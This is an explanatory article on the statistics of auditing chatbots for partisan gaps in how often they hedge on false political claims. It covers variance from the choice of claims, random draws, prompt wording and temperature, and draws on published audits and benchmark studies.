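# Can audits of language models detect small partisan gaps in hedging on false claims?

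## What a hedging gap is and how an audit estimates it

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When a user asks a chatbot about a false political rumour, the answer may correct the rumour plainly or hedge, for instance by presenting the rumour as one view among several. Researchers and journalists study this behaviour with audits, in which they give a model a prepared set of prompts and score its answers. An audit of partisan hedging compares how often a model hedges on false claims popular on the left with how often it hedges on those popular on the right.

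Interest in the comparison is partly political. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), an audit for The Washington Post, reports that Donald Trump and other conservatives have accused chatbots of bias against them, and that Trump's executive order demanding "neutral, nonpartisan tools" made Democrats fear a tilt the other way. A hedging gap of five percentage points would interest both sides. Whether an audit with tens or hundreds of claims could detect it depends on four sources of noise: the choice of claims, the random sampling of answers, the wording of the prompt and errors in scoring.

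### Hedge, side and gap

In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories for *Just Asking Questions*. One was the false claim that Democrats created and controlled Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida in October 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected it plainly, answering that no scientific evidence supports the idea and calling it a conspiracy theory. A hedge, to invent an example, might say that officials deny any role, but governments have experimented with weather modification for decades and many people still have questions. Every statement in that hedge could be true, but it doesn't reject the claim. The audit found a real hedge when it asked about the claim that Trump rigged the 2024 election. Grok-2 Mini, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, replied in its joking "Fun Mode": "There's evidence of smoke, but where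 there's smoke, there could be fire".

A hedge is an answer that qualifies or balances a false claim instead of plainly correcting it. Auditors need rules for borderline answers, and their rules differ. NewsGuard, a company that catalogues false claims, runs a recurring test called the *AI False Claims Monitor*. It counts an answer that repeats a claim with only a caveat as misinformation, and puts "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" in a separate class of non-responses. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, counted an admission of missing knowledge as a successful rejection of the false premise. The same reply would therefore pass in one audit and fail in the other, even if both teams applied their rules correctly.

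A claim's side is the part of the political spectrum where it is popular. The Hurricane Milton claim circulated mainly on the political right, which makes it right-coded. The claim that Trump staged the July 2024 attempt on his life is left-coded because FitzGerald and colleagues attribute it largely to left-wing social media users. Some false claims, such as the one that the government sprays harmful substances from aircraft, have no clear side, and this kind of audit has to leave them out.

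The hedging rate for a side is the share of answers to that side's claims that hedge. The hedging gap is the difference between the two rates:

hedging gap = hedging rate on right-coded claims − hedging rate on left-coded claims

If a model hedges on 32.5% of right-coded claims and 27.5% of left-coded ones, the gap is +5 percentage points. A positive gap means that the model hedges more often on falsehoods popular on the right, and a negative gap means the reverse.

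### What the gap leaves out

A hedging gap is different from a lean in a model's political opinions. Schaul asked chatbots policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college, and found that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Google's model usually presented both sides; The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figure as 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fact-checker could not mark any answer to these policy questions as correct, and Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher whose earlier study supplied the questions, told Schaul that people like a model to describe all the arguments. Presenting both sides of a debunked rumour, however, would count as a hedge. A model that leans left on taxes could have a positive gap, a negative gap or none, so an audit has to test it on false claims to find out.

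A hedging gap is also different from accuracy. A model that hedges on 60% of the claims from each side has a gap of zero but corrects badly, while one that hedges on 2% of left-coded and 7% of right-coded claims has a gap of 5 points but corrects nearly everything. A hedge also doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested knowledge and correction separately, using 38 political claims and the positions of four German parties on each. They first asked models directly whether a party held a position, then asked loaded questions that took a false position for granted, such as "Did the voters discover that the party favours this?" The direct questions measured knowledge, and the loaded ones measured whether the model would use that knowledge to contradict a user.

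The gap also has a sign, which several well-known measures of political bias lack. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a grader model compared answers to paired requests from opposing political perspectives, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness. The missing 5% could reflect better help for the left, better help for the right, or some of each. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also reports a bias score between 0 and 1. It shows direction only in a breakdown by type of prompt, where strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. A model with hedging rates of 25% on the left and 35% on the right has the same unsigned gap, 10 points, as a model with those rates reversed. Noise alone will also usually push an unsigned gap above zero.

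Anthropic's separate measure of "opposing perspectives" records caveats and counterarguments, so it is closer to a measure of hedging. But it applies to contested opinions, where users should often get a caveat.

### An invented audit, step by step

Suppose an audit puts 50 left-coded and 50 right-coded claims to one model, using one wording and taking one draw (one sampled answer) per claim. The model hedges in about 30% of its answers. The true hedging gap is +5 points, with hedging rates of 27.5% on left-coded claims and 32.5% on right-coded claims. "True" here means the gap that would be found with every claim of the kind, every reasonable wording, unlimited draws and error-free scoring. The example is invented because no real auditor knows the true gap.

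One hundred claims is more than several other audits used. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions, and Schaul used more than two dozen policy questions. OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI with more than 3,100 questions.

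The auditor first chooses claims, perhaps from the files of fact-checking organisations, and this choice is the first source of noise. A second auditor following the same rules would pick a different hundred, and the model might hedge on more of them. The nine theories used by FitzGerald and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. The chatbots countered the two left-coded claims, about the staged shooting and the rigged election, with facts and verified sources less consistently than they did the Hurricane Milton claim or the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. With only two left-coded claims, nobody can tell whether this apparent negative hedging gap comes from the claims' side, topic or age. Both were recent and concerned the 2024 campaign, and Gemini had a stock refusal for many political questions, which it gave 36 times in the audit.

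Next the auditor writes the prompt, for example "I read that [claim]. Is that true?" NewsGuard tries each claim in three styles: an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. FitzGerald and colleagues found that chatbots countered the theory in 78% of cases after leading questions and 73% after neutral ones. A shift like that doesn't change the gap if it is the same size on both sides. But a rephrasing may raise hedging more on one side than on the other. This is the second source of noise, and an audit that uses only one wording can't detect it.

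When the model answers, it normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correction one time and a hedge the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for the statistics of model tests, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. In the invented audit, the model answers each claim only once, so a claim on which it hedges 30% of the time is recorded as either a hedge or a non-hedge by chance.

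Last, a judge (a person or another model) labels each answer as hedged or not. In the audit by FitzGerald and colleagues, two human coders agreed very closely on which answers presented both sides as equals (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on which were non-committal (0.78). Each side has only 50 answers, so each wrong label moves the estimated gap by 2 points, while the true gap of 5 points amounts to two and a half answers.

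### Standard error, significance and power

Suppose the judge finds 14 hedges among the 50 left-coded claims and 17 among the 50 right-coded ones. The rates are 28% and 34%, and the estimated gap is +6 points. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the value it estimates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the textbook formula for a share p among n independent answers, √(p(1 − p)/n). It yields 6.3 points for the left-coded rate and 6.7 points for the right-coded rate. For the difference between two separate groups, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the root:

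standard error of the gap = √(0.28 × 0.72/50 + 0.34 × 0.66/50) ≈ 0.092, or 9.2 points

So the typical error, 9.2 points, is nearly twice the true gap, and even that is a low estimate. It includes error from the choice of claims and the randomness of the draws, because each answer belongs to a separately chosen claim. It leaves out error from the wording and from a judge who errs more often on one side.

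A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from about −12 to +24 points. If auditors repeated a valid audit many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes this long series, not the chance that any one interval is right. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, but a high proportion still overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

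A significance test assumes that the true gap is zero. If that and every other assumption of the analysis held, the P value would be the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed. For the 6-point estimate, it is about 0.5. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is 0.05 or less, which in this audit requires an estimated gap of about 18 points, or nine answers, in either direction. The 6-point estimate is far below that threshold, but this does not show that the model treats the sides alike because, as Greenland and colleagues point out, a non-significant result is also compatible with many other hypotheses. A true gap of +12 points fits the invented result as well as a gap of zero does, since each is 6 points from the estimate.

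Power is the probability that an audit finds a significant gap when a gap of a stated size exists. For a true gap of 5 points, the invented audit has a power of about 8%. The significance threshold is set so that an audit of a model with no gap would still produce a significant result 5% of the time, so the real gap hardly changes what the auditor is likely to report. In roughly one repetition in four, the estimate would even have the wrong sign. The rare significant result would also be misleading, because the estimated gap would have to be at least about 18 points, more than three times the true one.

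### These 100 claims, or all claims of the kind

The discussion so far assumes that the audit is about false political claims in general. An auditor could draw a narrower conclusion about how the model treats the 100 claims on the list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two targets. *New Report*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) presents the paper, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of models in the NIST data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

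In the invented audit, the standard errors for the two statements can differ widely or not at all, depending on how the model hedges. If the model always hedges on about 30% of claims and never on the rest, an auditor who repeats the test with the same 100 claims will get the same gap every time, so random sampling adds no error to the narrow statement. An auditor who picks 100 new claims each time will still get gaps that vary with a standard error of 9.2 points. If instead every claim has the same 30% chance of drawing a hedge, the choice of claims makes no difference. All the noise then comes from the draws, and the standard error is 9.2 points for both statements. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and an auditor can't tell where from a single draw per claim.

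The narrow statement is enough for a company checking whether an update changed its chatbot's answers to a fixed list. An accusation of partisan bias is a general statement, so it needs the wider interval. It also requires assuming that the questions are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite population, as Miller's formulas do. The formulas cannot justify that assumption, and auditors usually pick claims by hand from those that fact-checkers have already examined. If fact-checkers have examined the crudest rumours of one side and the subtlest of the other, the audit will find a gap caused by the selection of claims, and adding more claims from the same source will not remove it.

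## Variation between claims and between repeated answers

An auditor who asks a model about each claim several times can estimate how much noise comes from the choice of claims and how much from variation between repeated answers. Collecting more answers per claim reduces only the second kind of noise, so the number of claims limits the audit's precision. In the invented audit, with 50 claims a side, the standard error would stay above the true gap of 5 points however many answers the auditor collected per claim.

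### Two parts of the variance

Each answer scores 1 if it hedges and 0 if it doesn't. A claim's true hedging rate is the share of answers that would hedge if the model answered it an unlimited number of times. For example, if one partisan side has only two claims, with true rates of 10% and 50%, its average rate is 30%. Both rates are 0.2 from that average, so the variance between claims, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.04. Repeated answers to a claim with rate p have a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the first claim and 0.25 for the second, or 0.17 on average. The variance between claims and the average variance between repeated answers add up to 0.21, which is also the variance of one answer to a claim picked at random, 0.3 × 0.7.

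The law of total variance says that this always works:

total variance = variance of the true rates across claims + average variance of draws within a claim

The first term is the claim variance and the second is the draw variance. Wang (2025) applies the same law to benchmark questions in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calling the two terms data variance and prediction variance.

If an audit takes k draws on each of n claims, the variance of its estimate for one side is the claim variance divided by n, plus the draw variance divided by n × k. Increasing k shrinks only the second term. The hedging gap is the difference between two such estimates, and their variances add because each claim belongs to only one side. By contrast, when two models answer the same claims, a claim that tends to elicit hedging raises both models' rates, so much of its effect cancels in the difference.

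Suppose that in the invented audit the claim variance and the draw variance are both 0.09 on each side. A claim variance of 0.09 corresponds to a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 30 points. The true rates would vary this much if the model never hedged on half of the claims and hedged 60% of the time on the other half. At a hedging rate of 30% the total variance of an answer is 0.21, and the remaining 0.03 comes from claims whose rates shift when the prompt is rephrased. Without that part, the standard error of the gap with one draw per claim is

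√(2 × (0.09 + 0.09)/50) ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 points

which is a little less than the 9.2 points from the textbook formula. Ten draws per claim lower it to 6.3 points, and no number of draws can bring it below 6.0. More claims can:

| Claims per side | Draws per claim | Answers in total | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 8.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.0 points |
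| 100 | 1 | 200 | 6.0 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.7 points |

One answer to each of 200 claims is thus as informative as an unlimited number of answers to each of 100 claims. Auditors still have a reason to prefer collecting more answers per claim, because another answer costs a fraction of a cent, while a new claim needs a fact-check and a defensible partisan label.

A few repeated draws are still useful because they let the auditor estimate the draw variance and the claim variance separately. With two draws per claim, the draw variance is half the share of claims on which the two answers differ. In the invented audit, they would differ on 18% of claims. The claim variance is harder to estimate because the observed rates differ between claims partly by chance. With two draws per claim, the variance of these rates includes half the draw variance, which the auditor has to subtract. Wang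 tested estimates without this correction, using five answers to each question of a mathematics benchmark. The uncorrected estimates of how much the difference between two models varies from question to question had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

### Claims as a sample

An audit that draws a general conclusion has to treat the claims it tests as a sample from a larger group. Psychologists have argued for half a century over whether to treat test items this way. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticised studies that tested a handful of words on many people and drew conclusions about language in general. He called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the analysis treats the chosen words as fixed, as if they were the only words of interest. A significant result in such a study suggests that the effect would recur with new people and the same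 words, but gives little evidence about what would happen with new words.

*Taking advantage of between- and within-participant variability?* describes how researchers in Clark's tradition analyse their data twice, once by participants and once by items. In the by-items analysis, they average all participants' responses to each item and test whether the effect holds across items. Auditors can do the equivalent by averaging the draws for each claim and then comparing the 50 left-coded averages with the 50 right-coded ones.

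Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same problem in their own field. In studies of implicit attitudes, for instance, participants see photographs of particular Black and white people, a sample of the many photographs the researchers could have used. The researchers want to draw conclusions about attitudes to the groups, but they seldom account for this sampling. A partisan audit has a similar design, in which the Hurricane Milton rumour represents right-coded claims as a photograph represents a group.

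In the invented audit, an auditor who takes ten draws on each claim has 500 answers per side. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points, when the real one is 6.3. If the model had no hedging gap, this auditor would still report a significant gap in more than a third of audits, instead of the intended 5%. With 100 draws per claim, the share would rise to about three quarters, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the real one barely changes.

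A large sample of one kind can make it easy to overlook a small sample of another. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, criticises a study in which more than 250,000 people received emails from senders with names associated with a Black or a white identity. The senders with Black-associated names got fewer replies. But the study used only 10 names, so its evidence about names in general was much weaker than the number of recipients suggests. The study had repeated its analysis with each name left out in turn. Mitterer recommends a regression that includes the variation between names. Statisticians call this kind of regression a multilevel model.

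An auditor may object that only the claims on the list matter, and Wang accepts this for some tests, such as a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. In the invented audit with ten draws per claim, the standard error for the fixed list is 1.9 points. But if other auditors picked their claims at random from the same population, the gaps on their lists would vary around +5 points with a standard deviation of 6.0 points, and about one list in five would have a negative gap. An auditor with such a list could correctly find that the model hedges more on the list's left-coded claims, although the opposite is true for claims in general.

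In an intermediate case, an audit might test half of a small population of claims, such as 100 rumours from each side about some election. The part of its variance that comes from the claims would be about half as large, and the floor would fall from 6.0 to 4.2 points. This reduction applies only if the audit's conclusion is limited to that election.

Auditors can also select claims at random, as the formula assumes, instead of picking them by hand. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, collected 24,611 claims from the archive of the fact-checking site PolitiFact and randomly selected half of each year's claims. An auditor who did the same, and labelled the false claims by political side, could generalise at least to the claims PolitiFact checks. For a list picked by hand, the standard error gives a rough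 idea of how much results would differ between auditors who choose claims in similar ways.

### Matched pairs

Matching can lower the floor without adding claims. A matched pair consists of a left-coded and a right-coded claim that are alike in everything but side. The auditor calculates the difference in hedging within each pair and averages the 50 differences. This helps if the true rates of partners are correlated, so that a left-coded claim that invites hedging tends to have a right-coded partner that does too. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the true difference within a pair is

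2 × 0.09 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.072

instead of 0.18, and the floor for 50 pairs falls from 6.0 to 3.8 points.

Matching claims does not reduce the random variation between repeated answers, because the draws remain independent however similar the claims are. Matching lowers the standard error only from 8.5 to 7.1 points with one draw per claim, but from 6.3 to 4.2 with ten, so an auditor who matches claims should also repeat the questions. These figures assume a correlation of 0.6 between the hedging rates of matched claims. Pairs that look alike may have unrelated rates, in which case repeating the questions cannot bring the standard error below 6.0 points. An auditor who estimates the correlation from single answers will also underestimate it, because random variation between draws would reduce a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.3.

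Good partners for real claims can be hard to find. FitzGerald and colleagues tested the left-coded rumour that Trump rigged the 2024 election. Its obvious partner is the right-coded claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election from Trump, since both allege a rigged presidential election. But when the audit took place in November 2024, the 2024 rumour was only weeks old, whereas courts and election officials had rejected the 2020 claim years earlier and news organisations had covered it extensively. A model trained on that coverage would probably correct the 2020 claim more firmly. The pair would then suggest a negative hedging gap caused by differences in the claims' age and fame.

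If a difference of this kind favours the left in some pairs and the right in others, it only adds noise. If the left-coded claim is usually the newer one in its pair, the difference biases the measured gap, and auditing 5,000 pairs instead of 50 does not reduce that bias. DeVerna and colleagues note that most claims in their test were older than the test and that models may do worse on newly emerging ones. Matching claims by date is therefore a sensible minimum. Fame is harder to match, but an auditor could estimate it by counting news articles or search queries.

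Claims also differ in how plainly false they are. PolitiFact rates statements on six levels from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and researchers who need only two categories have to choose where to divide the scale. Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, counted "half true" statements as false and reported that excluding mixed verdicts did not substantially change their results. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it would cause problems in a hedging audit, because a good answer to a half-true claim should be qualified. If one side's list contained more half-truths, a model that answered every claim well would still show a gap. Pairing claims with the same rating reduces the problem, but a rating is a fact-checker's judgement, and two claims rated "False" may not be equally easy to refute.

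Strict matching excludes popular falsehoods that have no counterpart on the other side. If right-coded rumours in circulation were more often elaborate conspiracy theories and left-coded ones more often misquoted statistics, comparing only similar claims would also remove any resulting difference in hedging that users encounter. Matched pairs are the right design for testing whether a model treats equivalent claims equally, but sampling claims as they circulate is better for testing whether the model hedges equally often on the falsehoods popular on each side.

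### Uneven pools of fact-checks

Auditors who take their claims from fact-checkers depend on what fact-checkers have published. Chuai and colleagues analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, examined between 2008 and 2023. Similar numbers of statements mainly mentioned Democrats (4,455) and Republicans (4,403). Compared with true statements, however, false ones had 88% higher odds of mentioning a Democrat and 26.5% lower odds of mentioning a Republican.

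A false statement about a Democrat is often an attack that circulates on the right, so the party of the politician it names doesn't show which side it favors. Chuai and colleagues found that false statements leaned pro-Republican on average. They measured the lean crudely, by combining the party of the politician with the amount of anger, disgust and contempt in the wording, and about 73% of the statements named no politician from their list. Still, the results suggest that an auditor will find right-coded falsehoods about politicians more easily than left-coded ones. The study doesn't establish whether this is because falsehoods are more common on the right, as some of the research it cites indicates, or because fact-checkers choose more of them to check.

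Having unequal numbers of right-coded and left-coded claims increases the standard error only slightly. In the invented audit, with one draw, it would be 9.3 points for 70 right-coded and 30 left-coded claims, compared with 8.5 for an even split. An uneven list of comparable claims would be better than an even list that includes obscure or borderline claims to fill up the scarcer side. Suppose an auditor insisted on 50 of each, ten of the left-coded claims were such fillers, and the model hedged on those ten 60% of the time instead of the usual 27.5%. The left-coded rate would rise by 6.5 points, and the gap would change from +5 to −1.5.

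### Swapping one word: the PolBiX test

The closest match for a claim is the same claim in slightly different words. Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) built a German test on this idea in *PolBiX*. They collected pairs of words that refer to the same thing but carry different political connotations, such as "social contributions" and "mandatory contributions", partly from the literature and partly from a language model. Then they searched news articles and fact-check datasets for statements containing one word of a pair and swapped in the other. Two annotators, working in succession, accepted only 930 of the 3,677 candidates as having kept their factual meaning. Six models judged both versions of each statement as true or false in three runs, with both a plain prompt and one that asked for objectivity.

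Political connotation had little consistent effect. Jakob and colleagues tested it for significance 33 times, across combinations of model, prompt and topic area. Their results table marks six of the tests as significant, although its caption gives the number as four. These six effects didn't all go in the same direction. OpenAI's o4-mini rated left-leaning versions as more truthful on social topics and right-leaning versions as more truthful on economic ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rated left-leaning versions as more truthful with the plain prompt, but right-leaning versions as more truthful on economic topics with the objective prompt. Judgmental words had a much clearer effect, making models significantly more likely to call a statement false in 32 of the 33 tests.

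The result about judgmental words is more useful for audits of hedging. If one side's vocabulary is more loaded, a bias against loaded language could look like a political preference in a comparison that ignores such words. Even two statements that differ by one word can therefore differ in more than political side. The side labels were also uncertain, as five annotators agreed only weakly on whether a replacement shifted a statement to the left or right (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22). Up to nine statements share the same word pair, but the regression has no term for this and so treats them as independent evidence, which is a mild form of Clark's fallacy.

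PolBiX required models to answer "True" or "False", so it couldn't measure a hedging gap, and only 353 of its 930 original statements were false. Swapping the wording shows how a model reacts to political vocabulary when the facts stay the same. Rumours popular on the left differ in their facts from those popular on the right, so rewording can't turn one into the other.

### What temperature does to the draws

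Some auditors try to remove draw variance by lowering a setting called temperature. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, called tokens, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. At temperature 1, it samples from these probabilities. At another temperature T, the software first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 make the likeliest tokens more likely, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely one.

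If the first word of an answer decides whether it hedges, a hedging word with a probability of 30% at temperature 1 has a probability of about 16% at temperature 0.5 and is never chosen at temperature zero. A hedging word with a probability of 60% at temperature 1 is always chosen at temperature zero. In the earlier example, a model never hedges on half of the claims and hedges 60% of the time on the other half. At temperature zero it always hedges on the second half, which raises the overall hedging rate from 30% to 50% and the claim variance from 0.09 to 0.25. This removes the draw variance but increases the total variance, so with 50 claims a side the standard error is 10 points, compared with 9.2 for single draws at temperature 1.

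Temperature zero thus hides uncertainty in two ways. Hedging rates of 51% and 99% both become a hedge every time, so the auditor cannot tell which claims were close to the threshold. Identical results across repeated runs can also make the gap look exact, although another set of claims would give another gap. The measured rate changes too, so an audit at temperature zero may not describe the answers that ordinary users receive. Wang points out that averaging over many draws reduces the noise without changing the expected result, whereas lowering the temperature may change it. DeVerna and colleagues used temperature zero, as did Jakob and colleagues where the model allowed it.

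The setting also doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. The servers that run a model add up long lists of rounded numbers, and the order of the additions can depend on which other requests they are processing at the time. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and that word affects the rest of the answer. Companies also update their models, and Wang calls low temperature and fixed random seeds "brittle" because they work only with exactly the same model. Some models, such as o4-mini, have no adjustable temperature.

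Low temperature can also inflate an audit's standardised effect sizes, which divide a difference by the standard deviation of the responses. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, gave the questions from 14 psychological and behavioural studies to four models from 2024 and collected 1,000 responses for each set-up. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes were above 4.0 and the largest was 21.6, while none in the human studies exceeded 2.0. The models gave nearly the same answer every time, so even a small difference between two conditions was large compared with the standard deviation. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one.

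The same would happen in a hedging audit that divided the gap by the variation between draws. In the invented audit, the true gap of 5 points is 0.12 standard deviations if the standard deviation includes variation between claims as well as between draws. If the temperature left a standard deviation of only 3 points between draws, dividing by that figure would give 1.7. Reporting the gap in percentage points avoids this distortion, although temperature can still change the hedging rates.

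### How large the two parts are in practice

The equal split between claim variance and draw variance in the invented audit is an assumption. Wang has measured the two most extensively, using millions of answers to benchmark questions and more than 100,000 pairs of models. In most cases, repeated answers added more noise to the difference between two models than the choice of questions did. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the draws. For two versions of a model in training, tested on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of that due to the draws.

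These figures come from a different comparison than a hedging audit makes, so they don't show that repeated draws are the best remedy for noise in such an audit. Wang compared two models on the same questions, so a hard question lowers both scores and its effect largely cancels out in the difference. A hedging gap compares one model's answers to two different sets of claims. Wang also gives a closer example, for the programming benchmark HumanEval, with 164 questions and models that solve half of them. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions, averaging over many draws lowers the standard error from 6 to 4 points. If it uses the shared questions, averaging lowers it from 4 points to between 1 and 2. An audit without matched pairs resembles the first case, and its improvement from 8.5 to 6.0 points is similar.

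The measurements lend some support to the equal split. Wang found that the beta distribution, a family of bell- or U-shaped curves, describes how success rates vary from question to question. In the version that best predicted the noise, half of the total variance comes from the questions and half from the draws. At a hedging rate of 30%, each part would be 0.105, close to the 0.09 in the invented audit. The split also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the variance came from the draws at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

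All of these benchmarks score answers as correct or incorrect, and Wang leaves open whether the findings apply to other kinds of test. Hedging on political claims may well behave differently. In the audit by FitzGerald and colleagues, for example, Gemini gave a stock refusal. If a judge counts such a refusal as a hedge, and the model gives it every time certain names or topics come up, those claims have a hedging rate of 100% and no draw variance. More of the total variance would then lie between claims. With a claim variance of 0.15, the floor for 50 unmatched claims a side would be 7.7 points instead of 6.0. A pilot with two or three draws per claim would give the auditor a first estimate of the claim and draw variances before paying for thousands of repeated answers.

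## How the wording of the prompt changes the gap

An auditor who repeats one prompt learns how a model answers that prompt, but users ask the same thing in many other ways. Rephrasing the prompt can change the hedging rates without changing the gap, add noise that averages out over more claims, or change the gap itself. Only a change in the gap sets a minimum standard error that testing more claims can't lower. In the invented audit that minimum is 3 points, which matters little with 50 claims a side but accounts for most of the error with several thousand.

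### Three effects of rephrasing

Suppose the auditor changes the prompt from "I read that [claim]. Is that true?" to "I read that [claim]. Could that be true?", and hedging rises by 10 points on every claim because the new question is about what is possible. The hedging rates become 37.5% on left-coded claims and 42.5% on right-coded ones, so the gap is still +5 points. But a wording that halved the hedging rate on every claim would also halve the gap, and one that made the model correct nearly every claim would leave almost no gap, because the model would rarely hedge.

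Changing "I read that" to "I heard that" might make the model hedge more on a rumour about a leaked document and less on one about a remark at a rally, without tending to favour either side. In the invented audit, a claim's true hedging rate varies across wordings with a variance of 0.03, or a standard deviation of 17 points. This claim-by-wording variance raises the standard error from 8.5 to 9.2 points. Because such shifts average out over many claims, on their own they would produce a standard error of 3.5 points with 50 claims a side and 1.1 points with 500.

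A prompt's wording can also affect hedging on one side's claims more than on the other's. Suppose the prompt becomes "The mainstream media won't admit that [claim]. Is it true?" If the model's training text links this complaint with the political right, the model may hedge more mainly on right-coded claims. Hedging might rise by 1 point on left-coded claims and by 4 points on right-coded ones, which would widen the gap from +5 to +8. Testing more claims would not remove this effect, because the wording would raise hedging on the new right-coded claims too.

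The gap variance across wordings measures how much the true gap changes from one prompt wording to another. In the invented audit, the gap averages +5 points over all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation (the square root of this variance) of 3 points. About two thirds of wordings have a gap between +2 and +8 points, and about one in twenty has a negative gap.

The nearest real example is OpenAI's test of political bias, in which charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones. Neutral and slightly slanted prompts, which the company considers typical of ChatGPT use, produced little bias. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because OpenAI's prompts on a topic differ in content as well as tone. On one topic, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?", while the charged conservative one is a question about why so many young women are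 "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse.

### A floor that more claims cannot lower

With one wording and one draw for each of n claims a side, the standard error of the gap is

√(2 × (0.09 + 0.03 + 0.09)/n + 0.0009)

The inner brackets contain the variances of the claims, the claim-by-wording shifts and the draws. The last term is the variance of the gap across wordings, which is the square of 3 points and is not divided by n. The table compares the standard error an auditor would calculate from the answers with the actual standard error. Its last column gives the share of audits that would report a significant gap if the average gap across wordings were zero.

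| Claims per side | Calculated standard error | Actual standard error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.2 points | 9.6 points | 6% |
| 500 | 2.9 points | 4.2 points | 17% |
| 5,000 | 0.9 points | 3.1 points | 57% |
| unlimited | 0 | 3.0 points | nearly all |

In an audit with 50 claims a side, the wording of the prompt adds less variance than everything else combined. The two are equal at about 470 claims a side. Even with unlimited claims, the wording leaves a standard error of 3 points. An audit has an 80% chance of finding a gap significant only if the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, so its chance of detecting a gap that holds across wordings in general would be below 80% for any gap under about 8.4 points. For the true gap of 5 points, the chance would be about 38%.

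The auditor can estimate the claim variance by comparing different claims and the draw variance by comparing repeated answers, but can't detect this error because every answer comes from the same wording. If the audit finds a gap of +8 points, the average gap across wordings may be +8, or it may be +5 with a wording that adds 3. The answers would look the same in both cases. Resampling the claims, which is how many analysts calculate intervals, doesn't help because every resample contains the same wording. The resulting interval is valid only for that wording, and adding more claims only narrows it around that wording's gap.

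Testing a second wording can in principle reveal the error. In the invented audit, the true gaps under two wordings would typically differ by 4.2 points. But with 50 claims a side and one draw per wording, claim-specific shifts and random draws would make the two estimates differ by another 9.8 points or so, and the auditor couldn't tell these causes apart. Even an auditor who measured the gap perfectly under five wordings would estimate the gap's standard deviation across wordings with an error of about a third. Auditors running a small audit therefore have to take a figure for this variance from larger studies or state that they are assuming one.

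### BiAxisBias: five ways to ask for agreement

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested whether rephrasing a question changes models' answers about stereotypes. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 200 statements that attribute a trait to a social group, and asked in five ways whether the model agreed. The wordings were very similar, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The models ran at temperature zero and had to answer yes or no. In 274 of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement (17.1%), the answer changed at least once across the five wordings.

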